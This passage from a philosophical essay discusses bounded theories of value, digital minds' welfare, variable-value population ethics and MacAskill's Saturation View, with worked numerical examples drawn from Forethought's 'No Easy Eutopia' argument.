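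Forethought bases a larger argument on the fat tail. On a linear view of value, each parcel of resources adds its own value to the total. Some arrangement of matter must then produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future contains as many copies of that arrangement as possible. Some other theories of value reject this conclusion. The arrangement might be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer producing a brief moment of bliss. If few other arrangements are even half as efficient, a civilisation could use every reachable galaxy for pleasant purposes and still miss most of the value available.

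Forethought adds that a person who is merely unsure about the fat tail should expect one. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the best use of resources is ten times as good as a typical one, and gives a 10 per cent chance to its being a million times as good. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,009.

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the kind of averaging that leads to fanaticism, since nearly all of the result comes from the less likely possibility.

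### The ceiling on each theory of welfare

*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) uses the term "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces the most pleasure possible per unit of energy. For a hedonist, this would be the most efficient use of resources. Hedonium would leave out whatever pleasure does not need. For instance, much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. If hedonium is possible, a hedonist should think that almost all future pleasure depends on how much hedonium exists, and that life on Earth hardly affects the total.

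Pleasure might have a maximum intensity. It almost certainly does in a human brain, because a neuron must pause between firings, though we can't tell from this where the maximum is. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that, in any mind, pleasure is as intense as it can get once it takes up all of the mind's attention. They suspect that a larger, "more conscious" mind could still contain more of this maximal pleasure. If so, the amount of pleasure in one mind might have no limit even if its intensity does.

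A limit on intensity would not necessarily limit pleasure per joule either. In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) points out that hedonium would produce the greatest sum of pleasure, which might consist of many mild pleasures and no intense ones.

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody knows what a unit of pleasure is. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* describes a thought experiment of this kind, in which someone's pain increases very gradually and each change they notice counts as one step. This might work for a person, but it would be easy to inflate the count for a machine. A mind that stored its level of pleasure as a 64-bit number, and could tell every level from the next, would have about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> levels. One more bit of memory would double that number, but hardly anyone would think it had doubled the pleasure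 the mind could feel.

If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, as preference theories hold, it could take even fewer resources to produce. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a certain red button at least once. A single press could permanently satisfy any number of minds with the second preference, so the only other resources needed would be those for running the minds. Many preference theorists would not count such desires. Some exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, and others require that a person endorse the desire or feel something about it. Engineers could design minds that meet most of these conditions. Minds in a virtual world could want love, knowledge and achievement, endorse wanting them, and get them using few resources.

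Stronger preferences are harder to make sense of. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method measures how strongly a person wants one thing relative to other things that person wants. Multiplying all the person's utility numbers by a million would leave their choices the same, so choices alone cannot show that one mind wants anything a million times as much as another does. Some philosophers would put everyone's preferences on a common scale by giving each agent equal weight. That would rule out this type of utility monster, but it could also give a thermostat as much weight as a person, if a thermostat has preferences at all.

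On an objective list theory, some goods have a clearer ceiling than others. A digital mind could begin life with thorough moral knowledge and never do wrong, but its moral record could not then improve. Knowledge has no obvious ceiling short of the limits on storage. Shulman and Bostrom draw on an account of achievement from the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, in which the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans with many levels of smaller plans inside them. Achievement in this sense has no obvious ceiling either, since a mind that never tired could carry out plans far more intricate than any human's. Followers of Aristotle hold that a being flourishes by fulfilling its nature. A digital mind could flourish completely in this sense, but it is unclear what it would mean to do so a thousand times as much as a human.

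### Whether pain costs the same energy as pleasure

The same technology could presumably produce suffering. Shulman calls hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium", and argues that a joule should yield about as much pain in dolorium as pleasure in hedonium. Both feelings require similar awareness, memory and decision-making. Human pains may be stronger than human pleasures, but that reflects what helped our ancestors reproduce, and a designer maximizing either feeling could ignore that history. If Shulman is right, a hedonist who weighs equal amounts of pleasure and pain equally can expect a good future as long as it contains moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

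One reader of Shulman's post objected that many more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, so pleasure may depend on rare, orderly states that take more energy to maintain. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage in animals and that an artificial mind need not have the same link. The reply is convincing for a mind cut off from its surroundings, but a mind whose pleasure depended on the world actually being in good order would still need resources to keep it that way.

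Knutsson doubts that it is meaningful to ask whether a joule of energy can produce more pleasure or more pain. The question may be like asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride, when nobody has defined a unit of either. Even if pleasure and pain took the same energy to produce, a system that produces one might be much easier to build than a system that produces the other.

Some Epicureans would reject the symmetry for a different reason. As the Center for Reducing Suffering notes, they regard the complete absence of pain as the limit of pleasure. On that view, a perfectly contented mind already has the highest possible welfare, and no pleasure could be as good as the worst suffering is bad. Hedonium would give each mind no more welfare than an ordinary mind has when it is completely free of pain.

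### Whether these minds would have welfare at all

On a hedonist view, none of these gains has any value if digital minds feel nothing. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took the idea seriously.

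The figure also covers every kind of computer system, but the experts thought simulations of brains were the most likely to be capable of experience, and hedonium might look nothing like a brain. Stripping a mind down to whatever produces pleasure requires knowing what that is. Shulman and Bostrom mention that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. Either such systems can feel pleasure, in which case producing it could take very few resources, or those theories leave out something that might make it take many.

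Minds without experiences might still have welfare on other theories. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some AI systems already have it, focusing on language agents, which can plan over long periods. It argues that many theories of mental states, together with leading theories of well-being, imply that these agents are already better or worse off, though it does not claim to prove this conclusively. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median probability of 10 per cent that a computer system with no capacity for experience could have welfare.

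Comparing welfare across very different minds is difficult even if all of them are conscious. Caviola and Saad asked respondents what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common answer was zero. Some respondents expected welfare to grow more slowly than computing power, and some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others saw no reason for a limit near the human level. Ten years is a short time, so a low answer is compatible with a very high long-run limit.

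The scale of gambles can give such ratios a meaning, but each ratio is then a moral judgment about two lives, which someone has to make without measuring either mind. That person also has to decide what counts as one mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes this as hard when the same hardware and software can serve many roles at once.

Finally, some minds might achieve all their goals and still have neither positive nor negative value. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If happiness is just a satisfied reward function, a universe full of paperclips would be wonderful. A simpler case is an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Nobody would care which way it was set. The post concludes that other minds' experiences are valuable only insofar as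 they resemble human ones, which would rule out most of the gains from redesigning minds.

The switch shows that a label or a satisfied goal is not enough for value, but the conclusion about resemblance does not follow. One reader replied that a species without humour or love could use the same rule to dismiss the human versions of both. The author accepted this and did not think humour had any value apart from its value to humans. Anyone who thinks such a species would be missing something must accept that humans might be missing something too.

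## Theories on which value runs out

On the total view, a second flourishing galaxy adds as much value as the first. Several philosophers have proposed theories on which it adds less, and some of these put a ceiling on value. Most of the theories began as attempts to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any number of people with excellent lives, a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed sum.

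### Extra people who add less and less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that an extra person adds more value when there are few people than when there are many. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, reports that Hurka supported this with a comparison to endangered species, whose last few members people go to great trouble to save simply because so few are left.

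Philosophers call theories of this kind variable-value views. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, gives a standard form:

V = (average welfare) × g(n),

where n is the number of people who ever live, and g rises steeply at first and then flattens out towards a fixed limit. For example, measure n in billions and let g(n) = n/(n + 10). The table compares the results with the total view.

| World | Total view | Variable-value view |
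|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people with welfare 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 trillion people with welfare 1 | 10,000 | 0.999 |
| 100 billion people with welfare 100 | 10,000 | 90.9 |
| The same, plus 100 billion people with welfare 10 | 11,000 | 52.4 |
| The same 100 billion, plus 1 billion people with welfare −10 | 9,990 | 90.0 |

The first two rows show how the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. People with a welfare of 1 can never bring the value above 1, however many there are. The last three rows show a drawback. Under the theory, adding 100 billion people whose lives are worth living makes the world much worse, because it lowers the average. Adding them is even worse than adding a billion people whose lives are bad, a result philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

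A better choice of g would not help. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) prove that, within a broad class of theories, every theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, given a mild condition on very large populations. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who developed the version in the table, did not think it was completely correct. In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), he argues that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements, and recommends the total view for impartial comparisons, even though it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

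In Sider's theory, extra happy people add less and less value, but adding one is never bad. Sider ranks everyone with positive welfare from best off to worst off, then divides the first person's welfare by 1, the second's by r, the third's by r<sup>2</sup> and so on, with r slightly above 1. If r is 1.01, a population of equally happy people can never be worth more than 101 times as much as one of them. But this formula gives the most weight to those who are best off. In an example from Greaves, Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20. With r at 1.01, their combined value is 119.8, and it would fall to 119.4 if they shared their welfare equally. Sider offered the theory only to show that extra people could add less and less value without it ever being bad to add a happy one.

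All these theories limit how much value a larger population can add, but not how good a single life can be. In the table, g never exceeds 1, but the average can be as high as any individual's welfare can be. If a digital mind could have a million times a human's welfare, a world full of such minds could be a million times as good as an equally large human one. A variable-value view therefore limits total value only if there is a limit to the welfare of a single life.

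The limit on numbers may also be too high to matter. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) ask whether adding a happy present-day professor would make the world worse if the future holds a vast number of people with much better lives. Most people would say no. But the professor lowers the average, so this answer requires g to still be rising fairly steeply at that population. Spears and Stefánsson calculate how slowly g must flatten, using 120 billion past people and an optimistic guess at the number of future ones. On the resulting theory, 1.3 trillion people are better than 10 billion who are each a hundred times better off, whereas the total view requires just over a trillion.

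The same reasoning would push the limit higher for a larger future. If the future held 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives and adding the professor would not make things worse, g would still have to be rising at 10<sup>58</sup>. People who reject the judgement about the professor can accept a lower limit, but they must also accept that adding a happy life today could make the world worse just because later lives are happier.

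### When one good outranks another

Parfit later explored a different answer, which he called perfectionism. On this view, a change that involves losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse, even if it brings a great net benefit. He thought a century of ecstasy might be better than an eternity of muzak and potatoes, even though each day of that eternity would be slightly worth living.

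Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguish two claims about such goods. One good is strongly superior to another, or has lexical priority over it, if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. If real numbers measure the value of each good, even weak superiority means that the value of the lower good has a ceiling. A million years of potatoes can be better than a thousand, but no number of such years can be better than the century.

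An obvious objection is that ecstasy shades into potatoes by small steps, so there must be a step at which a barely noticeable loss of quality outweighs any gain in quantity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that this is partly right. Suppose there are six grades of pleasure, numbered from 10 down to 5, and m units of grade k are worth

k · m / (m + 1).

One unit of grade 10 is worth 5, which is more than any amount of grade 5, so grade 10 is strongly superior to grade 5. But no grade is strongly superior to the next one down. Two units of grade 9 are worth 6, more than one unit of grade 10. Grade 10 is only weakly superior to grade 9, because ten units of grade 10 are worth 9.1 and no amount of grade 9 can be worth more than 9. A series of steps can therefore add up to strong superiority even if no single step involves it, but at least one of the steps must involve weak superiority.

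In this example, value as a whole has a ceiling because every grade has one, but perfectionism does not require this. It limits the value of potatoes but need not limit the value of ecstasy. A perfectionist could still think that each further century of ecstasy adds as much as the one before, and could also be content with the same century repeated across the galaxy.

### The monoculture problem

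Many people would find that repetition disappointing. Forethought asks readers to compare two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives that person's life. Variety seems better, but two widely accepted principles imply the opposite:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, then that world is better.
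- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose that Variety has just three people, with quite different lives and welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, raising everyone to 10 while leaving their lives as different as before is an improvement. By Anonymity, the improved world is as good as a world with three copies of the best-off person, since both have three people at 10. The world with three copies is therefore better than the original Variety.

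The total, average and variable-value views all satisfy both principles, so they all have this result. Any theory that depends only on welfare levels must have it, because if everyone is at 10, a population of copies has the same welfare levels as a population of varied lives. Forethought calls this the monoculture problem. The problem would become practical if people could copy digital minds, because on most theories it would then be best to fill the universe with copies of the most efficient one.

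One reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that the copies would not be so happy. If each of them has the same memories of friends who do not exist, their relationships are fake, which makes their lives much worse on a preference or objective list theory. If they know they are copies, they live in a dull world where nobody meets anyone different. This is a good reply on those theories, but it only changes the size of what gets copied, since the best thing to repeat might be a town or a planet with its friendships intact. It is less clear whether a billion copies of one superb planet would be a disappointment.

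Forethought's main argument for variety concerns choices within a life. Offered an extremely long life, most people would want many kinds of wonderful experience rather than the single best moment repeated forever, even with a guarantee that they would never feel bored. Critics answer that nobody can really imagine such a guarantee, so the dread of boredom still influences their choice. On a preference theory, the example also does not show that variety has value of its own. Someone who wants a varied life is better off with one, so variety is part of their welfare.

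Works of art may be a better example. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have a value that its thousandth replica lacks, even if visitors enjoy the replica just as much. People who feel the same way about repeats of the same kind of experience have a reason to look for a theory that can express that view.

### How the Saturation View works

William MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, proposed one such theory, the Saturation View, in April 2026. On this view, the value of an experience depends on how good it is for the one who has it and on how many similar experiences there are. Forethought's draft compares this to shining lights on a colour wheel, where each point is a possible type of experience. Each good experience brightens its own point and those nearby, but no point can get brighter than a certain limit. The best world is the one that lights up more of the wheel than any other.

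The calculation has several steps. Each experience has a type, which includes its emotional quality, its content and which senses are involved, but not its level of welfare. A distance between types represents how alike they are. An experience adds intensity at its own type, in proportion to its welfare, and smaller amounts at types within a limited distance. If experience i has type t<sub>i</sub> and positive welfare u<sub>i</sub>, the intensity at a point s is

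I(s) = Σ u<sub>i</sub> · σ(t<sub>i</sub>, s),

where σ is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach. A saturation function φ then turns intensity into illumination. It rises ever more slowly and never goes above 1. Each point also has a cap C(s), the most value available there. The positive value of a world is the illumination added up over all the types:

V = ∫ C(s) · φ(I(s)) ds.

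Bad experiences get a separate calculation of the same form, and the result is subtracted from the total.

The view also requires that no experience can light up the whole landscape, so no monoculture can come close to the maximum. On this view, better experiences can light up a wider area than barely good ones, and barely good experiences together can light up only a limited part of the landscape, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion.

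An older idea is that two minds in exactly the same blissful state are one mind, so a copy adds nothing. Scott Alexander used this idea in a story about why God allows evil. MacAskill points out, in replies to comments on Forethought's draft, that if the idea were right, we could fill the universe with value by changing a trivial detail in each copy, such as the colour of an object in the background. On the Saturation View, a second copy is worth almost as much as the first, and changing the background colour makes almost no difference to its value.

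### A landscape of nine cells

Forethought's draft illustrates the theory with a landscape of nine types in a three-by-three grid. Barely good or barely bad experiences belong to the middle cell and affect only that cell. Experiences of more than trivial welfare belong to the other eight cells, and each spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. An experience in a corner reaches four cells, and one in the middle of an edge reaches six. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and each cell has a cap of 1.

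Suppose experiences of one corner type have a total welfare of 8, which adds 2 to each of four cells. Suppose also that experiences of an adjacent edge type have a total welfare of 6, which adds 1 to each of six cells, including those four.

| Cells | Intensity in each | Illumination of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that both types reach | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| The two that only the edge type reaches | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
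| The other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive value is 4. If another corner type has suffering of −4, it puts a negative intensity of 1 on each of four cells. This subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the positive value, so the world's overall value is 4 − 2 = 2.

A monoculture can reach at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains. A varied world can reach all nine, and its value can approach 9. If each of the eight types has a welfare of 3, for a total of 24, the value is already about 6.4, which is more than a monoculture could achieve with any amount of welfare. A world of barely good experiences reaches only the middle cell, and its value stays below 1.

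### What makes the value finite

The Saturation View needs two separate assumptions to put a ceiling on value. One is that φ is capped. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why φ should not be a logarithm, which also rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. If it were, enough copies of one experience could produce any amount of value, and the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism would both return.

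The other assumption is that the caps add up to a finite total. If there were infinitely many cells, each with a cap of 1 and each out of reach of most of the others, a world could gain value without limit by filling one new cell after another. The total stays finite if there are finitely many cells, or if the caps shrink quickly enough. For example, with caps of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, infinitely many cells would together be worth at most 2.

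With both assumptions in place, a tiny chance of an enormous prize cannot always beat a guarantee. Let V(B) be the value of a guaranteed outcome B and V<sub>max</sub> the total of the caps. A gamble that gives some prize with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth less than p · V<sub>max</sub>. The guarantee is therefore better whenever

p < V(B) / V<sub>max</sub>.

In the nine-cell world, a guarantee worth 6.4 beats any such gamble with less than a 71 per cent chance of winning, whatever the prize.

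Every bounded view gives a result of this kind, but the Saturation View also provides a reason for it. When the devil keeps offering ten times as much welfare with a slightly lower chance of getting it, a person can reasonably stop accepting once the extra welfare would be almost entirely near-copies of what they already have.

That point may be far off, though. MacAskill thinks approaching the maximum would probably take trillions of trillions of forms of life or experience. As with any very high bound, people far below it would still have to take gambles that are extremely unlikely to pay off.

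### When the universe is infinite

Because value is bounded, the Saturation View can give an ordinary number to every world, including those with infinitely many people. In the nine-cell landscape, infinitely many copies of one edge type have a value of 6. Adding a single experience with a welfare of 6 on the opposite edge raises the three dark cells from 0 to 0.5 each, which brings the total value to 7.5. On the total view, both worlds have infinite value and neither is better. The Saturation View also ignores where in space people live. It therefore avoids a problem that Forethought finds in Ord's hyperreal method, which implies that moving happy planets closer together can make up for adding a great deal of suffering.

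Readers of Forethought's draft soon pointed out a worse possibility, that value has already reached its limit. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type of experience already occurs infinitely often, and nothing anyone does will change the universe's total value. The draft accepts that this may well be true of the actual universe.

MacAskill leans towards using hyperreal numbers to break such ties. An extra happy experience would then add an infinitely small amount of illumination even in a region that is already full, so helping someone would still correctly rank above not helping. But any ordinary chance of an ordinary gain outweighs an infinitely small gain, so anyone unsure whether the landscape is full should act almost entirely on the assumption that it is not. The draft does not discuss this consequence, which seems sensible and makes the objection less serious in practice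 than it appears.

### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously the better world. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and, by assumption, nobody's better, so the change is hard to justify to the person who ends up worse off.

*The reified referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point more sharply with an example of two people in sealed rooms. In one world, one person has a foot massage while the other eats a wonderful meal. In another, both eat the meal. All of these experiences are equally good, and neither person will ever learn that the other exists. On the Saturation View, the first world is better, although neither person has any reason to care which world they are in.

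MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also reject Pareto. He adds that a varied life includes moments less good than the best one, and nobody thinks that choosing such a life wrongs the person at those moments. If the boundaries between people are not morally important, as many utilitarians hold, the same should be true across lives.

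The reply about art may persuade people who already think that a universe containing only a Vermeer is better than an empty one. It won't persuade people who think only welfare matters, and the theory's defenders most need to persuade them, since the theory assigns value only to welfare and how it is distributed. The comparison with a single life is weaker, because someone who lives a varied life can remember it and be glad of it, but nobody experiences the variety between two sealed rooms.

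Defenders of the total view are in a similar position, since nobody experiences a total either. The post's answer is that a sum at least counts only what people feel, while the Saturation View discounts a joy because of something its owner cannot feel. That difference is real, but it does not settle the matter, because many people also make judgements about patterns of welfare. They think it better for two strangers to have a welfare of 6 each than for one to have 2 and the other 10, even if the two never meet.

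### Cheap suffering

If good experiences saturate, bad ones may too. Suppose one corner type in the nine-cell landscape already contains 4 million units of suffering. Adding another 4 million, which would hurt exactly as much as the first, would lower the world's value by only 0.000002. Adding one barely good experience with a welfare of 0.001 to an empty middle cell would raise the value by about 0.001. On this version of the theory, adding both would therefore be better than adding neither.

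MacAskill considers this kind of problem the strongest argument against the view. One response is to let the badness of suffering add up without limit. But then fanaticism returns for bad outcomes, because a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a minute chance of enough slightly bad lives. Another response is to keep a limit on badness but make it much larger than the limit on goodness. Some amount of suffering would then outweigh any possible amount of good, and MacAskill is unsure whether this is a problem.

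He also argues that other bounded theories have the same problem. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. An act would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If there is a limit to how bad a world can be, and the second world is close enough to it, the act has positive expected value. This shows that the problem comes from limiting badness and not from valuing variety, but it doesn't make the result easier to accept. A very high limit would make such cases rare, as MacAskill suggests, but would not remove them.

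Some readers also objected to the theory's implication that a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than one with equal suffering of a single kind. MacAskill weakly shares the intuition that it is worse, but notes that the theory could treat all suffering as one type. This would answer the objection, but all suffering would then count towards the same limit, so once there was enough of any kind, more suffering of every kind would make things only slightly worse.

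### Lives on the far side of the universe

On the Saturation View, the value of a happy life depends on who else has lived a similar one. The average view and Hurka's have a related problem, which Sider illustrates with someone deciding whether to create a hermit who will never meet anybody. On these views, the right choice can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Tarsney and Thomas call a theory separable if the value it assigns to a life doesn't depend on other people's lives in this way. The total view is separable, but no theory that values variety can be, because variety is a relation between lives.

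MacAskill argues that the value of new lives depends only mildly on what other lives exist. If each experience covers only a tiny part of the range of possible experiences, ancient Egyptians and distant aliens don't affect the value of new lives unless those lives are much like theirs. When two populations cover separate parts of that range, their combined value is the sum of their individual values. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society already existed, it would seem natural to think that creating something new would be better than making one more.

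The saturation function could also stay almost straight for most of its length. One that would do this is

φ(x) = x / (1 + x<sup>10</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup>.

This curve is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its maximum. So the theory would agree closely with the total view in ordinary circumstances, much as Einstein's physics agrees with Newton's at low speeds.

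A commenter on Forethought's summary of the view replied that the Repugnant Conclusion does not arise in ordinary circumstances either. If implications for vast populations count against the total view, they must count against the Saturation View too. This is a fair point. On the Saturation View, a person with a wonderful life could add almost nothing to the world's value because similar people exist too far away to ever be observed, and nobody could find out whether this was true.

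The choice of value-bearer also matters here. If the theory counts whole lives, it can be better to help someone with a very unusual life than to give a larger benefit to a worse-off person whose life resembles many others. MacAskill therefore leans towards counting experiences. But then the best world might consist of people whose great joys and great miseries almost cancel out, so that each life is barely worth living. This is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, though MacAskill does not find it repugnant.

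### A theory made to fit

The draft acknowledges that its landscape does not describe anything people have discovered. It suggests thinking of types, distances and reach "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who draws the map and adjusts the function to fit his own intuitions will get whatever results he wants. The essay also gives a different reason why variety matters, taken from John Stuart Mill: people find out which lives are worth living by trying many of them, and no theorist can work out the answer in advance.

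Adjusting a theory to fit considered judgements is a normal way to do ethics, and the total view's defenders also have to explain why its simplicity outweighs its unwelcome results. But a result that a theory was adjusted to produce is not evidence for the theory. The clearest case is the condition that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the landscape of possible experiences. One commenter called it an ad hoc patch, since barely good experiences might be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill replies that barely good experiences occupy only a tiny part of the range of welfare, and that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, may not come in a barely good form. Both points make the condition more plausible, but neither shows how much variety there is at each level of welfare.

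The ceiling has less support than the value of variety. The intuition that the thousandth copy adds little is a reason to cap what any one type can contribute, but it doesn't imply a limit on how much variety is worth having. If there were always another kind of wonderful experience to discover, as different from the rest as music is from friendship, someone who loved variety would have good reason to think that value could keep growing. MacAskill says that value has an upper limit because "there is only so much evaluative terrain to be illuminated", but the draft assumes this without proving it. Its other reason for a finite total is that it avoids fanaticism, but that supports any bounded view.

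## Choosing among long-term futures under a ceiling

If value has a low ceiling, a free and prosperous civilisation around one star might come close to reaching it, and the main task would be to avoid losing that future. If the ceiling is high, or if only resources limit value, the same civilisation might miss almost all the value it could have created. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* examines which is more likely.

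### A pleasant future and its possible flaws

The test case is a future that Forethought calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in the solar system at any one time, all wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others and to choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

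Common-sense utopia may or may not be a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of a best feasible future. If it isn't, then a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and that is hard to believe.

Forethought's argument starts with the fact that many moral views imply a catastrophe is happening now, although most people do not see it as one. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million killings a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. People who give moral weight to animals count tens of billions living in misery on farms. These views can't all be right, but if one of them is, a society can have an enormous moral flaw that most of its members do not notice.

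Common-sense utopia might have flaws of this kind. Its people might own digital minds as people now own software, and so leave them much worse off than they could be. Or they might give every digital mind a vote, and the fast-growing digital population would soon outvote the humans, which would be a disaster on the view that human values are especially important. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. If they let whoever arrived first claim other stars, a few people could end up with nearly everything, but equal shares would leave many resources with people who had no use for them. On some environmentalist views, settling other stars would itself be a mistake. Often there is no safe choice, because avoiding a catastrophe on one view means causing a catastrophe on another.

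Even a technical error could be very costly. Suppose a civilisation with a million years ahead of it discounts future value by 2 per cent a year, and that it should not discount at all. It would accept one extra unit of value next year in exchange for losing half a unit in every year from 200 years' time onwards, because it would value the whole loss at only

½ · 1.02<sup>−200</sup> · (1 + 1/1.02 + 1/1.02<sup>2</sup> + …) ≈ 0.49 units.

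The true loss would be about 500,000 units. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of Forethought's essays, starts the losses after 150 years. With that delay, the discounted loss is about 1.3 units, so the civilisation would actually refuse the trade, but the general point holds.

### Value as a product of factors

One flaw could ruin a future if value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. For example, a future might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is 0.02.

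In Forethought's toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average value of a future is

(½)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.03,

and even a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. Forethought compares these with the 99.9th percentile, which scores 0.48. By its own definition, a best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64. A mostly-great future must then score at least 0.32, and only about one future in 160 does.

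Most of this pessimism comes from multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, about 62 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The pessimism also depends on assuming that the factors are independent, but they might all be high in a wise society and low in a foolish one. If all five scores were always equal, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great, even with value still calculated as a product.

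To support multiplying the factors, Forethought gives the example of someone who has good health, money and friends but suffers from severe depression. That person may be closer in well-being to the median person than to the happiest. This is plausible, but it does not show that every factor works this way. A hedonist might consider a future without happiness worthless whatever else it contained, but a happy and free future with little variety would still seem to have considerable value.

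Psychology may also explain why a great future seems within reach. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and find more to want. They may make the same mistake about utopia. But wanting more does not prove that much value is missing, since people could go on wanting more even in a future close to the ceiling.

### Theories that a modest future could satisfy

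Forethought calls a theory of value "fussy" if, roughly, a surviving civilisation would have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching a mostly-great future, by that theory's standards, without a serious effort to bring about the best outcome. It calls more forgiving theories "easygoing". The classification covers only theories that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The first is that any two prospects can be compared, which MacAskill admits is a very substantive assumption. If common-sense utopia and a galactic civilisation can't be compared, no number measures how far one falls short of the other.

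On linear views, where value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, few futures achieve most of the value available. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve one 20-billionth of that value. Filling every galaxy would not be enough either, because the result also depends on how the resources are used. If the value of different uses has a fat tail, most resources must go to nearly the best use.

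Common-sense utopia occupies one star out of about 10<sup>22</sup>. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be about 10<sup>17</sup> times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia, even if both futures used their resources equally well. A person can accept this and still think it wrong to gamble on other people's behalf, but many would reject the comparison itself.

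Their objection can apply even when the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of one twenty times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble is twice as good in expectation, yet it seems a terrible bet. Some of that reaction may reflect concern for the people alive now, who would probably die, rather than a belief that value has a ceiling.

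MacAskill considers whether even a linear view might need fewer resources than this. Someone who wanted to maximise the chance of creating infinite value would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would help less. The same would be true of someone who hoped to bargain with distant civilisations, or with the makers of our universe if it is a simulation. He replies that such a future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual.

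A ceiling on the value of the whole universe may make little difference to how humanity should choose among futures. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total amount of good only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth curve relating value to the amount of good is nearly straight, so the value humanity adds is almost proportional to the good it creates. Suppose humanity could create at most one unit of good, the rest of the universe contains a million units, and a universe with x units in total has a value of x/(x + 1,000,000). If humanity created half a unit, it would achieve 50.00001 per cent of the difference it could make.

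Tarsney and Thomas extend their result about the average view to variable-value views. When the unaffected population is large enough, these views rank options as if each new person added their own welfare minus that population's average welfare. A thousand times as many new people at the same welfare level would then make a thousand times the difference.

But some theories stay curved no matter how small humanity's share is. On the toy bounded view, where each further galaxy closes half of the remaining gap, two galaxies always achieve 75 per cent of the most humanity could add. Flourishing galaxies elsewhere reduce the value of everything humanity might do by the same proportion, so they don't straighten the curve. Tarsney and Thomas find a similar exception in a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and reduces each person's weight by a fixed fraction at every step. This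 theory never behaves like a sum, even with an enormous unaffected population. Forethought's argument therefore depends both on how a theory approaches its ceiling and on how large the universe is.

### Limits on what humanity can add

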